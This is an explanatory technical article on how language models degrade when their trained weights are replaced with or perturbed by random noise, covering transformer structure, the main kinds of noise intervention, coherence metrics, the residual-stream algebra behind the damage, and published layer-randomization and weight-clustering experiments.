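# What happens when a language model's weights are replaced with random noise, and what that shows about trained weights

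## Weights, layers, and the ways of adding noise

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token, appending it to the text and repeating. A working model differs from a useless one of the same design in its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers in its matrices. Training determines these numbers, and they stay fixed when people use the model.

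Researchers sometimes deliberately damage a language model's weights by replacing some of them with random numbers, or adding random numbers to them, and then measure what the model can still do. With enough damage, the model stops producing sentences and instead repeats one token or strings together unrelated words. The amount of damage this takes varies greatly, depending partly on where the weights are in the model.

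### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds that recent open models are still structurally similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. OLMo 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, is a convenient example because its developer, the research institute Ai2, describes it in unusual detail in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

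The first matrix is the embedding, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for the current token is the initial value of that token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices, Q, K and V, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model scores the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix, O, maps the mixture back into the residual stream.

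The MLP treats each token separately. Its gate and up matrices each expand the 4,096 numbers to 11,008. The gate's output passes through a smooth nonlinear function, SiLU, then multiplies the up matrix's output entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the result back to 4,096:

MLP(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Each of these three matrices holds about 45 million weights.

Vectors that keep receiving additions tend to grow, so the model rescales them with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older step, LayerNorm. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ:

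RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of xᵢ²)

With the gain set to 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) both come out as roughly (0.85, 1.13). Size disappears and direction survives. In the usual arrangement a whole layer then reads:

h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x))
y = h + MLP(RMSNorm(h))

(OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs of the two parts instead of their inputs.) The plus signs mean that a layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it. A layer that outputs zeros therefore passes the token's vector on unchanged, while a layer full of random weights changes it.

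After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score uᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t)

The number t is the temperature, and values below 1 shift probability towards the tokens that are already most probable. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so even a good model gives every absurd continuation a small probability.

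Some of the newest models differ from this outline. Tencent's Hy4, listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, has four parallel streams instead of a single residual stream. Most of the noise experiments are on the simpler design.

### What training changes

Training starts from noise. Ai2 drew OLMo 2's initial weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. A model in that state spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, Ai2 trained the 7B model on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. It repeatedly adjusted the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next.

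Replacing trained weights with noise at the usual initialization scale changes their size as well as their arrangement. A standard deviation of 0.02 is the common starting point for dense language models, though *OLMoE* (2024) notes that two DeepSeek models started from 0.006. Trained weights differ far more between models. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (Aizpurua, Singh and Orús, 2026) reports the variance of one gate matrix in several models, which works out to a standard deviation of about 0.014 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.18 in the 135-million-weight SmolLM2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would therefore be somewhat larger than the trained weights in the Llama matrix and about a ninth the size of those in the SmolLM2 matrix.

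### Five ways to damage a matrix

Let W be a trained matrix and E a matrix of the same shape, filled with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows five interventions on a 2×2 example of W whose entries have mean μ = 0.01 and standard deviation s = 0.05. The draw is E = [−1.0, 0.6; 1.4, −0.4] throughout, and semicolons separate matrix rows. The last column gives the resulting matrix's output for the input x = (1, 2).

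| Intervention | Formula | Resulting matrix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | W | [0.08, 0.02; 0.00, −0.06] | (0.12, −0.12) |
| Additive noise, σ = 0.01 | W + σE | [0.070, 0.026; 0.014, −0.064] | (0.122, −0.114) |
| Replacement at the initialization scale, σ₀ = 0.02 | σ₀E | [−0.020, 0.012; 0.028, −0.008] | (0.004, 0.012) |
| Replacement with matched mean and variance | μ + sE | [−0.04, 0.04; 0.08, −0.01] | (0.04, 0.06) |
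| Weight shuffle | W′ᵢⱼ = W at position π(i, j), with π a random reordering of positions | [0.02, −0.06; 0.08, 0.00] | (−0.10, 0.08) |
| Zeroing | 0 | [0, 0; 0, 0] | (0, 0) |

Additive noise keeps the trained weights in place, and at this noise level it barely changes the output. At σ = 1, the same formula would add noise much larger than the weights. Both kinds of replacement discard the trained weights and differ only in scale. The matched version reproduces μ and s only loosely with four entries, but almost exactly with 45 million. The shuffle is the most selective of the five methods because it keeps every trained value, including outliers, and destroys only their arrangement.

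The arrangement of weights in a matrix matters because the weights in neighbouring matrices are matched to it. The 11,008 hidden units of an MLP have no natural order. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) explains that one can reorder the hidden units of such a network, make the corresponding change in the adjacent matrices, and get exactly the same outputs. A weight shuffle scatters a matrix's individual entries without changing the adjacent matrices, so the next matrix receives inputs that no longer match its weights.

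There are two ways to replace a layer's weights with noise at the initialization scale. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) distinguishes re-initialization, which restores the random values a layer had before training, from re-randomization, which draws new values from the same distribution. In both cases, the other layers keep their trained weights and the network is not retrained. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the layers had adapted during training to each other's particular initial values, so re-randomizing any layer cut accuracy to chance, while re-initializing any layer except the first did little harm.

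*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two scales in language models, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version used the weights saved from before training, a second used fresh Gaussian weights matched to each trained matrix's mean and variance, and a third kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest. All three predicted text very badly. On some internal measures, though, the matched versions resembled the trained model more than the untrained version did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains this.

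Noise can also be scaled to each weight. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) multiplied weights in a picture-naming model by noise, w′ = w(1 + N(0, σ)), which changes large weights most and leaves zeros at zero. Their σ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. If σ is a standard deviation, between 18% and 31% of the affected weights change sign. They preferred noise to zeroing partly because they could increase it gradually. The mildest settings lowered naming accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the harshest left only 10% to 25% of names correct.

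### Why "random noise" names no single experiment

The description "replaced weights with noise" omits most of the details that determine the result. Aizpurua and colleagues varied nearly all of these details within one set of models. They first simplified each matrix so that its millions of weights shared a few dozen values, which barely hurt the models. Then they replaced the shared values of a single matrix with random draws that had the same mean and variance. They measured the results by perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text (lower is better).

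Depth made the largest difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, noise in the MLP gate matrix raised perplexity from a baseline of 9.08 to 9.76 at layer 10, 47.3 at layer 30 and 2,260 at layer 1. SmolLM2 was not as sensitive near the input. Its perplexity rose from 27.5 to 42.6 with noise in layer 1, 43.9 in layer 10 and 70.0 in layer 28. The choice of matrix mattered little at layer 10 of the Llama model, where noise in the query matrix gave a perplexity of 9.83.

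Scale can matter as much as depth. One distortion of the layer-10 values kept their order but increased their variance 55-fold, which raised perplexity to 1,160. Rescaling the distorted values to the original mean and variance brought it down to 9.09. The harm also grows with the number of layers changed. Random values sorted into the original order did almost no harm in one mid-depth matrix. Across two whole layers, with the scale uncorrected, they raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold in all three models that Aizpurua and colleagues tested this way. With the scale corrected, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity stayed within 1.6 times its baseline until more than half its layers had been changed.

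Results also depend on the random draw. For a compressed 3-billion-weight Llama, Aizpurua and colleagues report two results for what looks like the same random replacement at layer 10, 20.98 and 13.22, against a baseline of 12.32. Different draws probably explain the gap, since each replacement uses only 32 random numbers. Yang and colleagues followed the better practice of repeating every setting with 50 random seeds. A usable description of a noise experiment therefore includes the kind of noise, its scale relative to the trained weights, the components and layers affected, and preferably the spread over several draws.

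### Measuring coherence

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among nine tokens. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of 32,000, but perplexity can go higher than the vocabulary size when a model puts high probability on wrong tokens. One order-breaking replacement in a late layer raised SmolLM2's perplexity to 665,943, although its vocabulary has only about 49,000 tokens.

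Perplexity can rise long before a reader would notice any change in the output. Suppose the right token has probability 0.6 and damage to the weights lowers it to 0.4, with no other token above 0.2. Greedy decoding still picks the same token. If this happened at every position, the text would be identical, while perplexity would rise by half, from 1.67 to 2.5. A few very bad predictions can also raise perplexity. If one token in a hundred becomes 100,000 times less probable and the other ninety-nine are predicted as well as before, perplexity rises by about 12%.

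Task accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, is a separate measure from fluency. Many benchmarks don't require the model to write anything. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to a few fixed answers, so with four options a ruined model still scores about 25% by chance. Benchmarks that require a written solution are more demanding, but their scores don't track fluency either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that removing a layer could badly damage a model's ability to do mathematics while leaving its prose largely intact, or make it ramble after a correct answer.

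Degenerate text itself comes in two forms. Here are two invented examples, not the output of any model:

- Looping: "the river was the river was the river was the river was"
- Unrelated words: "lamp seventeen of Tuesday gravel under bracket violin soon per walnut the"

4-gram repetition detects the first. It is the share of four-token sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the formula as 1 − (unique 4-grams / all 4-grams). Counting words as tokens, the looping line has nine 4-grams, three of them distinct, so it scores 0.67. The second line scores 0, as good prose of that length would.

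BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed Self-BLEU, which scores each generated text against all the others and averages the results. A high value means that the model keeps writing the same thing. Word salad gets a low value, which counts as diversity on this scale, so neither measure can show that text makes sense.

Perplexity has the opposite blind spot when researchers apply it to a model's own output. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generated 5,000 passages from an undamaged GPT-2 Large with each of several decoding methods and scored them with the same model:

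| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Self-BLEU (4-grams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |

The loops have by far the lowest perplexity. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to feedback, in which each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that the model gave to the next one. This held for most phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones. After a few rounds, continuing the loop is the most probable prediction. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) calls the failure at low perplexity the "boredom trap" and the one at high perplexity the "confusion trap". Low perplexity is a good sign only when the model is scoring text that people wrote.

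In the greedy row, nearly three quarters of the passages ended in a loop even though the weights were intact. Repetition after weight damage is therefore evidence of harm only when compared with the intact model's repetition rate under the same decoding method. Noise outside the weights can also cause repetition or other broken output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), an interpretability study, used Gaussian noise to corrupt a model's processing of its input, and 6 of 10 test cases produced repeated characters, code fragments or web-page tags.

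## Why a random layer can do more harm than a missing one

A skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, while a layer of random weights adds something unrelated to the trained layer's output. By a first algebraic estimate, the random layer is worse, but by less than one might expect, so a collapse after randomizing a single layer needs further explanation.

For a given token, let h be the stream entering the layer, t the vector that the trained layer would add, and n the vector that the random layer adds. The correct result is h + t, so the squared errors are:

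Skipped layer: |h − (h + t)|² = |t|²
Random layer: |(h + n) − (h + t)|² = |t|² + |n|² − 2 t·n

The last term averages zero, because noise centred on zero is as likely to produce −n as n. It is also small in any one draw, since two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. That leaves |t|² + |n|².

If the random layer's output n is as long as the trained layer's output t, the squared error is twice as large as after skipping the layer, and the error vector is only 1.41 times as long. If n is ten times as long as t, the squared error is 101 times as large as after skipping. A random layer can do far more harm than a missing one only if its output is much longer than t, later layers are unusually sensitive to that output, or many layers are random.

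The loss could instead be more sensitive to losing t than to added noise. By standard calculus, a small error e raises the loss by roughly ½ eᵀHe, where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of the stream. (This ignores a first-order term, which averages to zero for noise but not necessarily for t.) Random noise points in no particular direction, so its expected effect is to raise the loss by ½|n|² times the average curvature. Training has presumably placed t in directions that later layers use, where the curvature should be above average. In that case, losing t raises the loss more than adding noise of the same length, and replacing the layer is less than twice as bad as skipping it. This conclusion depends on where t points, which is a conjecture.

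### How much a random MLP adds

The length of n follows from the size of the weights. Llama 3.1 8B has a stream of 4,096 numbers and an MLP with 14,336 hidden units. Aizpurua and colleagues measured a weight variance of 0.0002 in its layer-10 gate matrix. Suppose all three MLP matrices hold random weights with this variance. If the learned gain of RMSNorm is 1, the input has a mean square of 1 per entry and a length of √4096 = 64.

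1. Each gate output is a sum of 4,096 random weights times input entries. Its variance is 4,096 × 0.0002 = 0.82, which is a standard deviation of 0.91. The same holds for each output of the up matrix.
2. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) roughly halves small inputs and lets large positive ones through. For normally distributed inputs with variance 0.82, the mean square of its output is about 0.28.
3. Multiplying by the up matrix's output gives hidden values with a mean square of 0.28 × 0.82 = 0.23.
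4. Each output of the down matrix sums 14,336 of these values times random weights. Its variance is 14,336 × 0.0002 × 0.23 = 0.66, so its standard deviation is about 0.8.

The random MLP adds a vector of length about 52 across all 4,096 coordinates, or about 0.8 per coordinate. At the common initialization scale, a standard deviation of 0.02 in all three matrices, the same calculation gives 2.4 per coordinate. The weights are only 1.4 times as large, but the noise is three times as large because the increases in scale across the three matrices multiply.

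The gain matters even more. It multiplies the input of both the gate and the up matrix, so at small values the output shrinks with its square:

| Gain | Noise per coordinate | Length of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.45 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, point out that one can fold the gain into the matrix that follows it without changing the model's outputs. A gain of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as halving the gate and up weights. If an experimenter replaces only the matrices, the trained gains stay in place and scale the noise. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that MLP gains rise with depth in most of the 16 models they examined, including Llama 3 8B. The same random weights should thus add more noise in a late layer than in an early one. This may partly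 explain why noise did more harm in layer 30 of the Llama model than in layer 10, although that comparison does not rule out other causes.

### What the noise does to the stream

Whether 52 is a lot depends on the length of the stream. The next layer normalizes its input, so the useful measure is how far the noise turns the stream from its proper direction. The direction also carries most of the information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in seven models the stream's length at a given layer hardly varied between prompts.

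Let c be the clean stream, and let the noise be perpendicular to it and r times as long. The noisy stream then has length |c|√(1 + r²), and its cosine with the clean one is

cos = 1/√(1 + r²)

When several layers are random, the squared lengths of their independent noise vectors add up, so if each of L layers adds noise with the same r, the cosine is about 1/√(1 + Lr²). *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses the same step to explain why the stream grows with depth, since the sum of L independent vectors of length 1 has an expected squared length of L.

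| r | 1 layer | 4 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

These values don't account for the loss of the trained layers' outputs or any effect of the noise on later layers. Still, they suggest that a model might tolerate noise in any one layer but fail when the same noise is in all of them.

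Published stream lengths allow only a rough guess at r. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of steering models by adding vectors to the stream, mentions a length of about 50 at layer 10 in models with 16-bit weights. The steering strength used for its Llama model implies a length of about 14. With a gain of 1, noise of length 52 would turn either stream by 45 degrees or more. With a gain of 0.25, r would be between 0.06 and 0.2, and a single random MLP would barely matter. We can't use the theory to predict the harm in a particular layer without knowing that layer's gains and stream length.

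Aizpurua and colleagues measured the cosine directly for a milder intervention, randomizing only the gate matrix of layer 10. The next layer's normalized input had a cosine of 0.87 with the original in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.93 in the much smaller SmolLM2, which correspond to r = 0.57 and r = 0.38 by the formula. Perplexity rose by only 7% in the Llama model but by 60% in SmolLM2, even though SmolLM2's stream had turned less. A given change in the stream's direction evidently harms some models more than others.

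### Noise on top of the trained weights

Additive noise needs a different calculation, since the trained weights still contribute. Let the entries of a matrix W have mean zero and standard deviation s, and let the input x have no preferred direction. Each output of Wx then has a typical size of s|x|. The noise σE adds an error with a typical size of σ|x|, so

relative error of the output ≈ σ/s

Noise with σ = 0.001 gives a relative error of 7% in the Llama gate matrix, where s is 0.014. Producing the same relative error in the SmolLM2 gate matrix, where s is 0.18, takes σ = 0.013. The same noise level may therefore ruin one model but be harmless in another.

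Real inputs have preferred directions, so the error can be larger or smaller than the formula predicts. For example, the entries of the matrix [3, 0; 0, 1] have a root-mean-square size s of 1.58, so the formula σ/s predicts a relative error of 0.63σ. The actual error is about 0.47σ for the input (1, 0), which the matrix amplifies, and 1.41σ for (0, 1). If training aligns matrices with the inputs they usually receive, as seems likely, then σ/s overstates the error on ordinary text and would be more accurate for unusual inputs.

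If each of the three MLP matrices has an independent relative error of 10%, the output of the whole MLP is off by roughly √3 × 10%, or 17%. If every MLP adds a vector one fifth as long as the stream, that error is 3.5% of the stream's length, and after 32 such layers the cosine is still 0.98. Replacing the trained outputs with noise of the same length would lower it to 0.66. These figures are illustrative, but they show why adding noise to the weights can do much less damage than replacing them with noise.

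### What RMSNorm can and cannot absorb

RMSNorm discards a vector's size, so RMSNorm(ax) = RMSNorm(x) for any positive number a. Aizpurua and colleagues use this identity to explain why rescaled weights do little harm. In a model with a residual stream, though, the identity applies only when the whole stream is rescaled. Scaling one layer's down matrix turns h + t into h + at, where t is the matrix's output and h is the stream it is added to. The new sum generally points in a different direction, but the change is small if t is short compared with h. When Aizpurua and colleagues halved the weights of Llama's layer-10 gate matrix, the next layer's input had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. Doubling the weights gave 0.95.

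A constant offset is harder to absorb. Adding b to every weight of a matrix shifts every output by b times the sum of the inputs. LayerNorm removes this shift from the residual stream by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, but RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. Aizpurua and colleagues trained small transformers that differed only in their normalization, then shifted all the matrix weights by half a standard deviation. Perplexity rose 263-fold with RMSNorm and stayed the same with LayerNorm.

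RMSNorm does not remove a constant offset from the residual stream, but this is ordinarily harmless. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that the stream had, on average, almost no constant component, even in the two Llama models that use RMSNorm. An offset therefore pushes the stream in a direction that trained layers rarely encounter. LayerNorm does not fully protect against this. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, Aizpurua and colleagues raised perplexity about 1,200-fold by shifting a single MLP input matrix by four standard deviations. The shift reached the nonlinear function before any normalization could remove it.

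Noise centred on zero adds almost no offset. The average of 59 million random weights with a standard deviation of 0.014 is typically within a few millionths of zero. Such noise therefore does damage mostly by changing the stream's direction, which rescaling cannot undo. RMSNorm restores the noisy stream to the standard length by shrinking the signal and the noise by the same factor. At r = 1, the next layer receives the original signal at 71% of its normal strength, together with an equal amount of noise.

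### Why errors near the input may grow

In a 32-layer model, an error in the second layer passes through 30 more layers, while an error in the second-to-last layer passes through only one. How the error changes along the way depends on two opposing effects.

The first is dilution, in which an error that stays the same length becomes relatively smaller because the stream gets longer with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the stream's length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found growth by a factor of 8.8 over five sampled layers in a Llama model. If the error did not affect the outputs of later layers, noise with r = 0.5 at the first of those five layers would have r = 0.06 at the last.

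But the error also affects later layers, because they compute their outputs from the damaged stream. If each of them increased the relative error by 10%, thirty layers would multiply it by about 17. The evidence that early errors grow comes from measurement. In principle, one could derive the true factor by multiplying bounds on how much each layer can amplify an error, but Aizpurua and colleagues report that the product is too large to be useful. It allows for collapse even after edits that leave perplexity unchanged.

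Aizpurua and colleagues applied the same offset to each layer in turn and compared the final normalized vectors with the originals. In SmolLM2, the cosine similarity was 0.78 when the offset was in the first layer and above 0.99 for every later layer. The trend was the same but much weaker in the 8-billion-weight Llama, where the lowest similarity was 0.94. Amplification evidently outweighs dilution in the small model, at least for offsets.

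Some early layers may also perform a function that random weights cannot. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the first token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B is longest at layer 2, where it reaches 310 times the usual length. Random weights would almost certainly not produce such a vector. If later attention layers rely on it, randomizing the layer that builds it would disturb all of them. This conjecture would help explain why noise in layer 1 of that model is so destructive.

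In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds relative to the stream. The proportion was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Where t is short compared with the stream, skipping a layer does little harm, but noise of a fixed length can be many times longer than t. The gap between skipping and replacing should therefore be widest there, though the noise could still be harmless if the stream is long enough.

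### Random attention makes tokens more alike

Noise in the attention matrices also changes how attention mixes tokens. With the weight variance and inputs of the MLP example, random Q and K matrices produce attention scores with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Softmax turns these scores into mildly uneven weights, with a token one standard deviation above average getting 2.3 times the weight of an average one. The resulting mixture is about as spread out as an even average over half of the tokens.

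Two tokens that average over nearly the same set of values receive similar results. Under the same assumptions, their outputs have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the tokens' own vectors are unrelated and the values have nothing in common. The cosine is higher if the values share a component. A random MLP has the opposite tendency, since its outputs for two tokens are on average no more alike than its inputs.

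Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved what happens when a network consists of attention alone, without MLPs or the additions that carry the old stream forward. All token vectors converge to the same vector, a process known as rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. Let res(X) be what remains of the matrix of token vectors X after subtracting the single vector that best fits all its rows. After L layers,

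‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4βH/√d_qk)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

Here H is the number of attention heads, d_qk is the length of their queries and keys, and β is a bound on the size of the weights. If the first factor is at most 1 and the initial difference is 0.5, the difference is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and a hundred-millionth after three. The tokens converge this fast because attention mixes them more evenly as they become more alike, which makes them more alike still.

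The theorem does not depend on the weights being random. When Dong and colleagues removed the other components from three well-known architectures, they observed the collapse both before and after training. In a complete transformer, the residual stream prevents the collapse by carrying each token's own vector past every attention part. MLPs slow the collapse, and layer normalization makes no difference. Randomizing the attention in one layer should therefore make tokens somewhat more alike but not identical. If many layers have random attention, the similar vectors they add to each token could build up until they outweigh the differences between tokens. This buildup is a conjecture, because the theorem does not cover networks with a residual stream.

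### From wrong vectors to broken text

Identical final vectors give identical token probabilities, so if the final vectors at successive positions become nearly the same, the model keeps giving high probability to the same tokens.

If damage has instead turned the final vector in an unrelated direction, the token scores resemble random draws. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The highest score is then about 4.4, and softmax gives that token a probability of only about 0.0004, so sampling produces unrelated words. Greedy decoding takes the top token however small its lead, and if the final vector hardly depends on the input, it takes the same one every time. The same damaged model could therefore produce unrelated words with sampling and repeat one token with greedy decoding. With a standard deviation of 10, a handful of tokens would hold most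 of the probability, and sampling would repeat them too.

Milder damage can have the same result more slowly, because each generated token becomes part of the input. If a model picks a badly wrong token 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without such an error. After the first error, the model is continuing text unlike its training data, which makes another error more likely. Perplexity on human-written text does not measure this feedback, because the tester supplies the correct previous tokens at every step.

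It is less clear why the feedback so often ends in repetition. One plausible explanation is that damage weakens the information needed to choose new content more than it weakens the ability to copy. The most predictable continuation would then be a repeat of earlier text, and each repetition makes another more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues observed in undamaged GPT-2.

Intact models can also loop when their knowledge runs out. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. The smallest model named 47 constellations mostly correctly, then gave "Volans" for each of the remaining 41. In that model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output weights stopped the loops on the prompts used to find that neuron. Across four Gemma models, small edits of this kind reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 generations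 on new prompts and random seeds. Looping can therefore depend on very few weights, and a model that starts to loop after random damage may have lost much less than it appears to have.

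## Experiments that replace trained weights with random values

Much of the vocabulary for these experiments comes from work on image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues called a layer *critical* if resetting it ruined a trained network's predictions, and *ambient* if resetting it made almost no difference. In their digit classifier, every layer was critical when reset to fresh random weights, but only the first layer was critical when reset to its initial weights. Upper layers were more robust to resetting in wider networks and less robust on a harder set of images. How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the layer was critical.

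Residual networks were much more tolerant of random weights. Like transformers, they add each block's output to a running representation. Residual blocks that could be re-initialized with little loss of accuracy could also be re-randomized with little loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the unchanged running representation outweighs what the block adds. When they gave fresh random weights to four of a network's sixteen blocks at once, one in each stage, accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%. In an eight-block network, randomizing two blocks lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

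Blocks that were ambient when reset individually were often critical when reset together, especially in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues could still reset about half the layers together by spreading the resets across every other block.

They also trained new networks in which most blocks either kept their random initial weights throughout training or were left out from the start. The table gives the test error in percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on ImageNet, which is larger and harder.

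| Network | Intact | One block re-initialized (average) | Trained with random blocks frozen | Trained without those blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The values in the last column repeat because the two networks differ only in their number of blocks, so removing the extra blocks leaves the same network. ResNet50 did worse with frozen random blocks than without those blocks, but ResNet152 did almost six points better with them on ImageNet. Random weights can therefore be useful when the rest of the network is trained with them in place. This is also true of language models. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), models with random inner layers and trained embeddings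 wrote largely grammatical text.

An image classifier is an easier case than a language model. It gives one label per image, so an error matters only if it changes the top label, and its output doesn't become part of the next input.

### Separating a weight's value from its position

The most detailed replacement experiments on language models are those of Aizpurua and colleagues. Their method starts by sorting a matrix's weights into K groups of similar size, called clusters, and giving every weight in a cluster the cluster's average value. The simplified matrix is

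Ŵ[d, o] = c_L[d, o]

where the label L[d, o] is the number of the cluster that the weight at row d and column o belongs to, and c is the list of K shared values. The labels record where each value goes, and the list records what the values are. An experimenter can change either one and keep the other.

With K = 3, the values in the matrix [0.031, −0.012, 0.029; −0.010, 0.001, −0.011] form clusters with averages of −0.011, 0.001 and 0.030, and the labels are [3, 1, 3; 1, 2, 1]. The random draw for the three clusters might be 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01.

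| Change | Resulting matrix |
|---|---|
| Clustering only | [0.030, −0.011, 0.030; −0.011, 0.001, −0.011] |
| Random values | [0.01, 0.02, 0.01; 0.02, −0.03, 0.02] |
| The same random values, sorted | [0.02, −0.03, 0.02; −0.03, 0.01, −0.03] |
| Positions shuffled | [−0.011, 0.001, 0.030; 0.030, −0.011, −0.011] |

Weights in the same cluster still share one value after a random value replaces the original. Sorting the random values also keeps the clusters in their original order, so the cluster that had the lowest old value gets the lowest new one.

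Aizpurua and colleagues chose K separately for each matrix so that clustering it raised perplexity by at most 0.5. Most matrices needed 32 clusters. Clustering all of Llama 3.1 8B's attention and MLP matrices raised its perplexity from 8.64 to 9.08. The results below use 9.08 as the baseline.

### One matrix in the middle of the model

The main test matrix was the MLP gate matrix in layer 10, where 58.7 million weights in the Llama model share 32 values. These are the perplexities after changing that matrix alone:

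| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering only | 9.08 | 27.5 |
| Random values, sorted | 9.17 | 28.4 |
| Random values | 9.76 | 43.9 |
| Positions shuffled | 9.82 | 43.0 |
| The 32 original values reassigned at random | 20.67 | 3,151 |

Of these tests, the shuffle is the closest to replacing the weights with independent noise, because both break up groups of nearly equal weights. The test with random values keeps the cluster assignments, so millions of weights that were nearly equal before are still equal afterwards.

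Random values and shuffling raised perplexity by almost the same amount, presumably because either one makes the matrix's output unrelated to the original. In a later test on SmolLM2, the rank correlation between the old and new outputs after an unsorted random replacement was only 0.09. The shuffle result is therefore a fair estimate of how much perplexity rises when noise of the same size replaces everything training put into this matrix. The increase was 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, 24% for Qwen2.5 7B and 56% for SmolLM2. Model size can't be the only reason for the difference, since the Qwen model is nearly as large as the Llama model.

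Restricting the shuffle so that each weight stayed in roughly the same region of the matrix didn't help. In the Llama matrix, perplexity was 9.85 when weights moved only within their own row, 9.88 within their own column, and 9.82 within windows of 64 positions. In Qwen2.5, the column shuffle gave a perplexity of 17.6, worse than the full shuffle's 14.7.

The other six matrices in layer 10 of the Llama model gave similar results. Random values raised perplexity to between 9.77 and 10.42, and the attention output matrix O was the most sensitive. Sorting reduced the damage in all six, but less in Q and K (perplexity 9.48) than in the others (9.14 to 9.18).

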